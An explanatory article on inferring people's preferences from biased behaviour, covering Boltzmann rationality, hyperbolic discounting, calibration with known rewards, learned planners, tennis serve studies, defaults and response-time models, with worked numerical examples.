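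With enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer inferred rewards better than from a rational person. After 30 observed steps, fairly strong optimism gave the best results. For "illusion of control", the best setting was the reverse of the bias, where the person treats the possible outcomes as almost equally likely. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. A bias can therefore help if it has a suitable strength, but nobody has shown that real biases have such a strength.

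A rational person may behave identically under many rewards. Suppose tea is better than coffee by 1, 2 or 3 units. A rational person takes tea every morning in every case, so the observer learns only the order. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes tea 73%, 88% or 95% of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that a single choice like this can identify the true reward among the candidates if the person is Boltzmann-rational, even when it would reveal nothing about which is true if the person were rational.

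The proof assumes the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly, but in practice large rewards are hard to tell apart. An advantage of 5 units leads to about seven cups of coffee in 1,000 mornings, and one of 6 units to two or three.

Systematic biases can be informative in the same way. In a simulated grid with a hole in the ice, a rational walker always goes around the hole to the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted walker, who plans only five steps ahead, goes for the smaller reward when it is worth 1 and ignores it when it is worth nothing. So the observer can learn about the smaller reward only from the short-sighted walker.

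Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars, with four possible weights on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. The log loss was 1.383, which corresponds to a 25% probability for the true weight, the same as guessing. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those with a large enough weight on speed went off the road to overtake, and the log loss fell to 0.690, or a probability of about 50%. A second inference method, which looks for a single best estimate, also came closer to the true reward when the driver was short-sighted.

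One suggestion is that people could be taught to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The robot would then know how they plan, though someone would have to test how well people can keep acting this way.

### What goes wrong with the Boltzmann assumption

Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This made the inferred rewards less accurate, by much more than switching between any two correctly modelled biases did. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

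In the grid, for example, a walker who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because the large one is more than four steps away. A Boltzmann-rational walker would do this only if the small reward were not much smaller than the large one, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that it is not much smaller.

In many cases, an observer with a roughly correct model of the bias inferred rewards much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This held when the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength, and when the observer confused the two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor γ and a short horizon. But the observer needed a precise model to infer rewards better from a biased person than from a rational one.

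### A known discount function can hide the best policy

The observers in these tests also knew a lot about the reward. In the random environments, the reward was zero outside three known states and had only 64 possible forms. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask what an observer can learn when any reward function is possible. They assume that the observer knows the discount function, the type of planner and β.

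In their example, a person can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying it, they can exercise or go home, and if they exercise they later enjoy the benefit. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefit 30 and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights for delays of zero, one and two steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 from going home. After the person buys the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

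A naive person therefore buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

We can compare this reward with one under which the person simply likes having a membership and dislikes exercise. The fourth and fifth columns give a naive person's values, relative to going home.

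| | Buy / exercise / enjoy | Best policy at γ = 0.9 | Value of buying | Value of exercising at the gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to get fit | −1 / −16 / 30 | Buy and exercise | 1 | −1 |
| Likes having a membership | 1 / −1 / 0 | Buy and go home | 1 | −1 |

The Boltzmann formula uses only these relative values, so both rewards produce the same policy for every β. Under one reward, a helpful assistant that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 should encourage the person to exercise, and under the other it should leave them alone. The assistant cannot determine which reward the person has, even with unlimited observations of them at the same gym.

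Let e be the reward for exercising and j the reward for enjoying the benefit. The person's behaviour at the gym shows that e + j/2 = −1. At γ = 0.9, the value of exercising is e + 0.9j, which equals −1 + 0.4j. This is positive only if j is above 2.5, and the behaviour at the gym does not determine j.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very common. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward one step away a weight of 1/(1 + k) relative to one now. Unless the discount factor γ equals 1/(1 + k), for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the person but has a different best policy. This holds in any environment that ends within a fixed number of steps and in which the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one later state. Even if γ equals 1/(1 + k), such pairs of reward functions exist in some environments.

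The rewards that fitted the coffee drinker's behaviour at least had the same best policy, but those that fit a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour can have different best policies even if nothing in the environment changes.

The difficulty also affects rational people. The theorem applies equally to an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 whom an assistant judges by γ = 0.9. The difficulty arises whenever the assistant weighs the future differently from the person, as it must to correct someone's impatience.

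The theorem also leaves open how plausible the rivals are, and a single extra fact can exclude them. Suppose the observer knows that buying a membership has no appeal in itself and costs 1. The value of buying for the naive person then depends on how good the planned exercise looks from the start, and solving the equations gives the true values, j = 30 and e = −16.

The same fact doesn't help the observer with the sophisticated person, who doesn't expect to exercise, so the value of buying is −1 whatever j is. The observer could instead delay the benefit by one more step. The value of exercising at the gym would then fall to −16 + 30/3 = −6 for someone who wants to get fit, and stay at −1 for someone who gets nothing from exercise.

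The findings of Chan and colleagues are therefore consistent with those of Skalse and Abate. A known bias can make behaviour more informative about a reward that the observer has already narrowed to a few candidates. If nothing restricts the possible rewards, knowing the bias still leaves part of the reward undetermined, and the best policy may depend on that part.

### Estimating the preference and the bias together

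Usually the observer doesn't know the strength of the bias either, and has to estimate it along with the reward. Bayes' rule handles both at once:

P(reward, bias | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, bias) × P(reward) × P(bias).

To get a probability for the reward alone, the observer sums the results over all values of the bias, k. This is better than guessing a single value because the estimate of the reward then reflects the uncertainty about k. For Alice, the probability would be spread over a band of combinations, from weak impatience with a mild preference for the café to strong impatience with a strong preference for it. More walks along the same route would sharpen the edges of the band, but the prior would determine how probable each point inside it is.

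In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) applied joint estimation to three language models. Although the models are not people, they can make thousands of choices, and researchers can instruct them on what to value. The models played three games in which a player's own earnings can conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment. The reward had weights for money, equality and the environment, and another parameter set the share of the money weight that went to the partner's earnings.

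The planner had five parameters: β, a discount factor, the chance of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the previous action, and the chance of choosing at random. A player who contributes little to a common fund might care little about others, discount the later benefits, or fail to plan for them. Abels and colleagues note that a larger role for one of these explanations can offset a smaller role for another.

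They require the sizes of the three weights to add up to 1, which removes the familiar trade-off between β and the scale of the reward. They handle the other trade-offs with priors that favour careful, far-sighted planning, so when the choices are ambiguous, the estimate is tilted towards explaining them by a preference rather than an error.

They wrote 23 sets of instructions with known target weights, such as caring only about the environment. Across all the weights, targets and estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. The method distinguished extreme priorities well but recovered the exact balance poorly. For example, its average estimate of the money weight was 0.47 when the target was 1/3 and 0.48 when the target was 1/2.

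For models told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. In the second game, players harvest a shared resource, and harvesting less can both protect the resource and raise a player's own earnings, which may make the two motives hard to separate. But a model may not have followed its instructions, so a gap between the instructed weight and the estimate could mean either that the inference was wrong or that the model didn't do as it was told.

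The model that fitted preferences and errors jointly predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal planning and fitted only the preferences. It also outperformed a model that fixed the preferences at their targets and fitted only the errors. When Abels and colleagues used the fitted parameters in a different game, the model usually predicted choices at least as accurately as an optimal planner with the target preferences.

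This is good evidence that both sets of parameters help with prediction. It is weaker evidence that the method correctly attributes each pattern of behaviour to preferences or to decision-making, because two combinations of parameters that produce the same choices in all three games predict equally well. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

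## Can the bias be learned from tasks where the reward is known?

Joint estimation is ambiguous because the observer must infer both the preference and the error from the same choices. If the observer already knows what the person wants in another task, only the error is unknown there. The observer can measure the error in that task and use it to interpret choices whose reward is unknown, a method called calibration.

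Suppose the tea drinker also chooses repeatedly between a free pound and nothing, and takes the pound 98.2% of the time. The log-odds are log(0.982/0.018), or 4. If we measure rewards in pounds, the difference between the options is 1, so β is 4 per pound. The log-odds of tea over coffee were 1, which gives

4 × (reward of tea − reward of coffee) = 1,

so tea is worth 25 pence more than coffee. Calibration has supplied the size of the preference as well as its sign, since someone who tended to choose against their own wishes would usually have refused the money.

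This inference depends on β being the same in both tasks. If the person pays less attention to drinks than to money, and β is only 2 for drinks, tea is worth 50 pence more than coffee. If β is negative for drinks, the person prefers coffee. Sampling error matters much less. With 1,000 choices about the pound, the 95% confidence interval for β is about 3.5 to 4.5, so tea is worth between 22 and 28 pence more than coffee.

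Calibration can also show that behaviour contains no information about a preference. Suppose a person never takes their evening pill, and an experimenter puts a button next to the pill box and pays them £5 for each evening they press it. If they press it on 40% of evenings, they sometimes remember what they meant to do in the kitchen, so they probably skip the pill because they don't want it. If they never press it, they may be forgetting everything in the evening. The observer then has a good model of the error but still can't tell whether the person wants the pill, because they would skip it whether or not they wanted it.

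### Learning a whole planner

A value of β or a rate of forgetting describes one error that the observer thought of in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the entire planner from data instead. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer whose only bias model is hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

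One approach models a person's planner as a function of both the reward and the environment, and assumes that the person uses the same planner in sufficiently similar environments. The observer could still get the sign of the reward wrong, so the approach also assumes either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They represent the planner by a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated calculation of state values in a rational planner. A computer can adjust the network's parameters to fit the behaviour while holding the rewards fixed, or adjust the rewards while holding the network fixed. Their two algorithms combine these operations differently:

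- Algorithm 1 uses the known rewards. It trains the network on the tasks where the observer knows both reward and behaviour, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the other tasks.
- Algorithm 2 uses near-optimality. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, infers initial rewards with that network, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

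The tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. The six basic demonstrators were an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one that treated the most likely outcome of a move as even more likely, and an underconfident one that treated it as less likely. Each also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula.

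Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. For Algorithm 1, 7,000 of them came with known rewards. Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward by having a perfect planner optimise it and measuring the true reward the planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The last two columns of the table average the scores that the paper lists for individual demonstrators.

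| How the observer treated the planner | All 12 demonstrators | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Learned jointly from a near-optimal start (Algorithm 2) | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Learned jointly without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

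The two fixed assumptions were implemented with the same type of network, trained on simulated agents, so the comparison isolates the effect of learning the planner. On average, both algorithms did better than either assumption.

Much of this advantage came from handling noise rather than systematic bias. Without noise, assuming optimality worked as well as learning from known rewards. An observer who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and used the Boltzmann assumption for the noisy ones and optimality for the rest, would have averaged 85.7%, almost as much as Algorithm 2. Known rewards were more useful for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. Algorithm 1 scored 98.5% and 98.8% on them, against 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann assumption. This is the study's best evidence that learning from known rewards can correct a systematic bias, although some of the gain may come from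 learning how noisy these two demonstrators were.

An imperfect estimate of the reward could also score well. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality did well because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is, and going there and staying is nearly optimal. Many real decisions require balancing several goals, so finding only the most important one would not be enough.

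### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Joint training without the near-optimal start recovered almost none of the reward but predicted behaviour very well. Shah and colleagues tested prediction in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator, including those for a method that replaced the network with an exact planner.

| Method | Share of attainable reward | Actions predicted correctly |
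|---|---|---|
| Joint training without a near-optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Joint training with a near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method that predicted actions most accurately recovered the least reward, and the one that recovered the most reward was only slightly more accurate than guessing among the five possible actions. Shah and colleagues point out that high accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good, but that applies to all three methods.

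Joint training penalises only wrong predictions, so it cannot rule out a sign flip, in which the squares to avoid get high numbers. The predictions would stay accurate after the walls moved, but a machine that maximised the numbers would go to the wrong squares. Starting from a near-optimal planner makes high numbers stand for desirable squares before joint training begins. Predicting behaviour accurately, even in new environments, is therefore not by itself evidence that an observer has found the right reward.

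The 2.6% figure needs some caution because the appendix gives it for all 12 demonstrators, with the same margin of error, although their prediction scores differ. Shah and colleagues don't explain this. The inferred rewards may not have depended on the demonstrator, or the table may contain a mistake, so the 12 entries should not count as separate findings. A variant that alternated between adjusting the planner and the rewards has a different score for each demonstrator, from −8.7% to −0.8%, and these scores support the same conclusion.

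### The cost of an approximate planner

A value iteration network only approximates planning, and the approximation loses reward even when the demonstrator has no bias. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the attainable reward and Algorithm 1 recovered 86.9%. The paper's main text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but the appendix lists that number under the alternating variant and 88.5% under joint training, which is how the paper defines Algorithm 2. The approximation therefore lost about 10 to 12 percentage points, depending on which figure is used.

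Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The results in their appendix support this only for the six demonstrators without noise. The exact planner averaged 95.8% on these, even though it ignored the bias that five of them had. It averaged 48.1% on the six noisy demonstrators, and only 8.7% on the plain Boltzmann-rational one. Its average over all 12 was 71.9%, well below both learned planners. So exact planning helped more than learning the bias, but only when the observer was roughly right about the noise.

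They recommend a middle ground that combines flexible learning with what psychologists already know about biases, and they expect better differentiable planners to reduce the loss. Better planners would still need known rewards or a near-optimal start. They would also need data, and nobody could collect 7,000 complete policies from one person.

### What tennis players believe about their serves

Professional sport offers many real decisions in which the reward seems to be known. In tennis, one player serves throughout a service game, which goes to the first player with at least four points and a lead of two. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) give the server a reward of 1 for winning this game and 0 for losing it. The server chooses whether to aim each serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Because the reward is fixed, these choices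 can be evidence of the server's beliefs, such as how likely they think a serve to the left is to land in and win the point.

Anderson and colleagues estimated these probabilities in two ways for ten pairings of elite players, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves each. The first estimate used a flexible description of what happened after serves in each direction. The second required the same probabilities to explain the server's choices as well, assuming that the server chose the best direction apart from some Boltzmann-type noise. They interpret the second estimate as what the server believes, and the gap between the two estimates as an error in that belief.

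If servers knew the true probabilities and mixed their serves optimally, every direction would give them the same chance of winning, because if one were better, they could gain by using it more often. Anderson and colleagues found that the chances were usually unequal. Nadal won 71% of his service games against Djokovic, and they calculate that he could have won 91.5% by always choosing the best direction. This assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, though they expect a receiver eventually would.

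The beliefs they inferred depended on how far ahead they assumed the server plans. They compared models in which the server maximises the chance of winning the whole game, the current point or the current serve. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the point model did best for four pairings, the serve model for three and the whole-game model for one. For the other two pairings, a model that described the serves without assuming optimal choice did better than all three.

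For example, Nadal won 79% of his service games against Federer. The whole-game model can explain his serves only if he held beliefs under which he would have won just 64%. Under the beliefs in the point model, he would have won 81%. Even with a known reward, the observer has to decide whether Nadal is a far-sighted planner with very pessimistic beliefs or a more short-sighted one with fairly accurate beliefs about his overall chances.

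Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the lost games to false beliefs rather than poor planning. They estimate that Federer wins 81.8% of his service games against Djokovic with his actual strategy. With the correct probabilities, he would win 87.0% by thinking only about the current point and 87.7% by planning the whole game, a difference of only 0.7 percentage points.

Rawat and Rust note that this diagnosis requires restrictions on the form of the beliefs as well as a known reward. Without those restrictions, there would be 1,788 probabilities for one pairing, which Anderson and colleagues describe with 32 parameters. The model has to fit both the choices and the results of the serves, so the estimated beliefs are a compromise between the two.

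Other economists dispute that there is much error to explain. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates matched the theory very closely, and women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues think the disagreement is largely about "muscle memory", the effect of the directions of the previous two first serves. They found unequal chances of winning the point in nine of the ten pairings when they accounted for this effect, but in only two when they left it out. An observer who averages over situations can miss an error that varies between them.

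### Do the players only want to win?

In *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, Dupuy (2026) questions whether winning the point is the only reward. He uses data from the same public project as Anderson and colleagues, but studies how much risk players take with a serve rather than where they aim it. A risky serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss. A cautious one more often leads to a rally, an exchange of several shots. Many professionals serve more cautiously, especially on the second attempt, than they would if they only wanted to win the point.

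Klaassen and Magnus had treated such departures as inefficiency. Dupuy instead assumes that players maximise perfectly and may enjoy winning a rally more than winning with a single shot. He estimates that 119 of 151 players (79%) have this preference, and the estimate is statistically significant for 76 of them. According to his model, players who gave up this preference would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000.

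An example shows why the choices fit both accounts. Suppose a risky second serve wins 50% of points, 30% outright and 20% after a rally, and a cautious one wins 49%, 19% outright and 30% after a rally. A player who only wants to win should choose the risky serve. If a player values a point won in a rally 1.1 times as much as a point won outright, both serves are worth 0.52, and a player who values rallies more than that should choose the cautious serve. A player who cares only about winning but wrongly believes that the cautious serve wins 51% of points will also choose it.

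Dupuy supports his account with players' remarks about enjoyment and the fact that top players spend about 90% of their training on rallies. The training figure is weak evidence, since a player who cared only about winning would also practise rallies if that improved their results most.

If Dupuy is right, calibration on tennis could mislead an observer about other decisions. The observer would record a bias towards caution, and might then dismiss the same player's careful investments as a mistake. Data on the serves alone could not correct this error, because the impossibility theorem also applies to the calibration task. Calling a reward "known" is therefore a normative assumption. It is very safe when the reward is a free pound, but less safe when people may enjoy the activity for its own sake.

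Asking people what they are trying to do doesn't always reveal the reward either. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure execution error, the difference between where a player aims a serve and where it lands, which is also part of the planner. Match data doesn't show where players aim, so they asked eight college players to choose the best targets, marked these on the court with tape, and recorded 567 serves.

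In 57 of 64 combinations of player, first or second serve, and target area, the serves centred farther from the lines than the tape marking the player's chosen target. The centres were also much closer than the targets to the best aiming points that Sandholtz and colleagues calculated. An observer who took the tape as the true aim would conclude that the players tend to miss on the safe side. But the players may have aimed somewhere safer than they said, in which case the observer would be correcting for an error that doesn't exist.

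### From one task to another

Even a perfectly measured bias is useful only if the person has the same bias in the task the observer cares about. Shah and colleagues programmed each simulated demonstrator in the grids to keep the same bias throughout. They call such consistency a strong assumption about people, who probably plan in similar ways across variations of one task but may have different biases in different tasks, because they use rules of thumb specific to each.

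An observer can partly test the assumption on other tasks with known rewards. If β is 4 per pound, someone choosing between 50 pence and 20 pence should take the 50 pence about 77% of the time, since 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Most people would surely take it nearly every time. The two amounts are easy to compare, and mistakes may depend more on how hard the options are to compare than on how much money is at stake. If β varies even among choices about money, there is little reason to expect the same value for choices between tea and coffee.

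Passing such tests would make the assumption more plausible but would not confirm it for the drinks, whose rewards remain unknown. The tasks with the most certain rewards are usually artificial, such as games and choices about money, where an experimenter or the rules set the reward. An assistant at home has to interpret habits, half-remembered intentions and choices people make when tired. A calibration task that resembles those situations is more likely to produce the same errors, but its reward is usually harder to know.

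The button next to the pill box was meant to achieve both by offering a known payment at the same time and place as the pill. But the payment may change the error. If the promise of £5 helps the person remember the button and nothing reminds them of the pill, the observer will underestimate how often they forget the pill and wrongly conclude that they don't want it.

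## Which other evidence from people can separate a bias from a preference?

Instead of paying the person to press a button, an observer could ask whether they want the evening pill. Someone who forgets the pill at ten at night may well answer correctly at breakfast, when they are no longer tired. But people also make errors when they answer questions. They may say yes to please the doctor, or no because the pill embarrasses them. Answering is an action, so the answers are part of the person's policy and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. Other evidence therefore helps only if the observer knows or assumes something about how people produce it.

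### Each kind of evidence needs its own model

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a common form for such models. It treats many kinds of behaviour as choices that people make, often implicitly, in light of the reward. These choices include comparing two options, pushing a robot away and switching it off. Leaving the robot running is also a choice, since the person could have stopped it.

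To use this idea with the Boltzmann formula, an observer must specify which options the person had, what each option would mean for the reward, and how large β is. A wrong list of options causes further errors. Even with the right list, the answers differ from one kind of evidence to the next.

| Evidence | What the person chooses among | A likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two drinks on offer | Picks the drink mentioned first |
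| Correction | Keeping the drink or sending it back | Avoids the trouble of complaining |
| Stated wish | All the things they could say | Says what sounds sensible |
| Rating | The points on a scale | Avoids the ends of the scale |

Suppose an assistant serves tea to someone who prefers coffee by 1 unit, and the effort and awkwardness of sending the tea back reduce the person's reward by 2 units. With β = 1, the log-odds of sending it back are 1 − 2 = −1, so the person does this only 27% of the time. An observer who used the model for comparisons would ignore the reduction and conclude that the person prefers tea by 1 unit. With the right model, an observer who knew the size of the reduction would infer from the same 27% that the person prefers coffee.

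Ratings are hard to compare between people. If Ann gives tea 4 points and coffee 3, and Ben gives tea 5 and coffee 1, Ben's preference for tea looks four times as strong as Ann's. But it may be no stronger, because Ann may never use the ends of the scale. Stated wishes are often too general to apply to a particular choice. "I should drink less coffee" could mean no coffee tomorrow or one cup fewer a week.

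### When a second source helps

Suppose the tea drinker's log-odds in the kitchen are 1.0, but the tea box stands in front of the coffee and adds an unknown amount. With β = 1,

preference + effect of the box = 1.0.

When the person orders from a waiter in a café, they choose tea 65% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.6. If nothing in the café favours either drink, the preference is 0.6 and the box contributes 0.4. But if the waiter always names tea first, that may also affect the choice, and the observer has two equations with three unknowns. Adding more sources of this kind does not help, because ten sources give ten equations with eleven unknowns, the preference and one error for each source.

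So the observer must know more about the sources' errors than that they differ, such as the size of one error, that the errors are equal and opposite, or that they average out to zero across many sources. If the same error affects both sources equally, the second source adds nothing to the first. This might happen when the observer asks a tired person at ten at night whether they want their pill.

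A second source of evidence can also help with the sign flip. Suppose the person takes tea on 73% of mornings but, when asked in the afternoon, says nine times out of ten that they prefer coffee. If both responses come from the same preference and nothing else affects them, β must be negative for one of them. An observer who assumes that people seldom state the opposite of what they want can conclude that the morning choices go against the preference. Without that assumption, the observer can't tell whether the choices or the statements go against it.

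### Changing the default

An observer who controls the kitchen can create a second source whose error is related to the first in a known way. Suppose a machine makes tea every morning unless the person presses a button for coffee, and the person drinks tea 73% of the time. The observer then makes coffee the default, and the share of tea falls to 55%. The log-odds of tea are 1.0 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If a default adds the same amount to either drink, then

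preference + default = 1.0 and preference − default = 0.2,

so preference contributes 0.6 and the default 0.4. With 100 mornings under each default, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.3 to 0.9 for the preference and from 0.1 to 0.7 for the default.

Both numbers are still products of β and a reward, and the experiment does not rule out the sign flip. It also does not show whether the 0.4 is an error or a reasonable wish to avoid pressing a button.

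The calculation assumes that the two defaults are equally strong. If the observer assumes only that a default never drives people away from its own drink, the preference must lie between 0.2 and 1.0. The person then prefers tea, provided β is positive, but the observer cannot tell by how much. To test whether the defaults are equally strong, the observer could remove the default and make the person press a button for either drink. If the person then chose tea 60% of the time, the preference would be 0.4, the tea default would add 0.6 and the coffee default would subtract 0.2.

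The observer also assumes that the default adds to the log-odds. Instead, the person may be too sleepy to choose on some mornings and drink whatever the machine makes. If this happened on 18% of mornings and the person chose tea on 67% of the others, the observer would see the same 73% and 55%, but the preference would be 0.71 instead of 0.6. Without a default, this account predicts tea 67% of the time and the additive one 65%, so telling them apart would take well over a thousand mornings. The observer would serve the same drink under either account here, but in general an intervention can be used to estimate a preference only after the observer has specified how it affects choices.

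### Making an option fail

A default affects a choice as the person makes it, while other biases affect what people learn from their choices. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when an AI system could detect such a learning bias in its user.

In their model, the user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed probability of success that the user doesn't know. The user learns by Thompson sampling, a standard method that keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. A biased user sometimes perceives a failure as a success or the reverse, then learns correctly from what they perceived. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

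Biechy and colleagues first consider a static bias, in which the chance of misperceiving an outcome never changes. Suppose four options succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time, and the user perceives 75% of successes and 15% of failures as successes. The options then seem to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really had those success rates would have the same experiences and form the same beliefs. They prove that the two users are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices, however long the observer watches. In their simulations, two machine-learning methods and the best possible decision rule all did no better than chance at telling the users apart, even after 800 choices.

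One of their test cases closely resembles a sign flip. The user perceives 30% of successes and 80% of failures as successes, so learns to favour the option that fails most often. To the observer, this behaviour looks like that of an unbiased user for whom that option works best.

Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this result holds only if the observer does not know how often the options succeed. In the simulations, an observer who could see the real outcomes learned to distinguish the users.

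The other bias is confirmation bias. The more confident the user is that an option is good, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain starting beliefs, such a user has some chance of sticking with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones over 1,000 choices. An observer therefore cannot assume, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to, that the user's mistakes will fade with experience. Whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias is an open question.

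To detect the bias, the observer makes one option fail many times in a row and watches whether the user abandons that option. In the main simulation, the user starts by believing that this option succeeds 83% of the time and that the two alternatives succeed 33% and 38% of the time. After 16 failures, an unbiased user's estimate for the option falls to 23%. A biased user who perceives all 16 as successes raises the estimate to 95% and keeps choosing the option.

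The observer could identify the type of user with 95% accuracy after 16 rounds if they could force the user to keep picking the option, and after 27 rounds if they could only make the option fail when the user happened to pick it. Both numbers are far below the 260 rounds theoretically guaranteed to be enough for the forced version. Unbiased users suffered about 16 failures in the forced version and 10 in the other.

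The simulated bias was extreme, however. By the paper's formula, these users would initially recognise only about one failure in 3,600. For users who recognised one failure in twelve, the test took 18 rounds with force and 34 without. For those who recognised one in nine, it took 24 rounds with force, and without force the observer hadn't reached the same accuracy after 600. The study had no human participants, but when a small language model played the user, it reported success after at most 35% of failures, a much milder bias than the ones the test detected quickly.

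The method can also fail completely for a static bias. If the user overlooks some successes but always recognises failures, a forced failure looks the same to a biased user as to an unbiased one, so the original ambiguity remains.

Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and they say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They suggest low-stakes tests that people have consented to, with counter-evidence that people can check. The test also compares only two fully specified kinds of user, so someone who stays with a failing option out of habit could look just like someone with confirmation bias.

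### How long people take to choose

Response times provide evidence without any interference. Psychologists often explain them with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until one of them is far enough ahead. The evidence starts at 0, moves at an average speed μ, called the drift, and also fluctuates at random. The person chooses tea if the evidence reaches a boundary at +a, and coffee if it reaches −a. If the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per second, the probability of choosing tea and the mean decision time are

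P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ)) and mean time = (a/μ) tanh(aμ),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

The drift μ is the difference in reward between the options, and the boundary a describes the person's caution. In the first formula, 2a plays the role of β in Boltzmann's. As before, we can infer only the product of a and μ from the share of tea choices. But a cautious person with a weak preference takes much longer to decide than a hasty person with a strong one, as the table shows for three people who all choose tea 73% of the time.

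| Caution (a) | Strength of preference (μ) | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.46 seconds |
| 1.41 | 0.35 | 1.85 seconds |
| 2.83 | 0.18 | 7.39 seconds |

An observer can work out a and μ from the middle row. The log-odds of 1 equal 2aμ, so aμ is 0.5. Dividing 1.85 by the hyperbolic tangent of 0.5, which is 0.462, gives a/μ = 4. Multiplying the two results gives a² = 2, so a is about 1.41 and μ about 0.35.

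Response times can therefore separate β from the size of the preference. This relies on setting the variance of the random fluctuations to 1, which is a convention. If a person's drift, boundaries and random fluctuations all doubled in size, the probability of every choice and response time would stay the same. To compare the strength of two preferences, an observer has to assume that the evidence is equally noisy in both cases.

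The sign flip also remains. Someone who prefers coffee has a drift of the opposite sign to someone who prefers tea. But if the coffee drinker takes tea when the evidence favours coffee, and coffee when it favours tea, their choices and response times would be exactly the same as those of someone who prefers tea and takes the drink the evidence favours.

Response times can also help identify some biases. The formulas assume that the evidence starts midway between the boundaries, in which case tea and coffee choices take equally long on average. A default might instead make the evidence start closer to its drink's boundary. Someone with no preference, whose evidence starts 46% of the way from the midpoint to the tea boundary, also chooses tea 73% of the time, so their choices alone could not distinguish them from the tea lover in the middle row. But with a = 1.41, their tea choices take about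 1.2 seconds on average and their coffee choices about 2.5 seconds.

### Preferences without a model of the noise

The diffusion model makes quite specific assumptions, and a weaker one is enough if the observer only wants to know which option the person prefers. Suppose the person finds tea better by 1 unit on seven mornings out of ten, and coffee better by 3 units on the other three. They choose tea 70% of the time, yet coffee is better by 0.2 units on average. The Boltzmann formula rules this out by assuming the noise has a particular symmetric form. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) points out that choices cannot reveal even the direction of a preference without some assumption about the distribution of the noise.

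Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace this assumption with one about time, that people decide faster when the difference between the options is larger. They describe their condition for inferring a preference as a weaker version of first-order stochastic dominance, a standard way to compare two distributions. If the person has made at least as many tea choices as coffee choices within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every time limit, then tea's average value is at least as high as coffee's. In the example, the coffee choices would be the fast ones, so coffee would be ahead at short limits and tea at long ones, and the observer could draw no conclusion.

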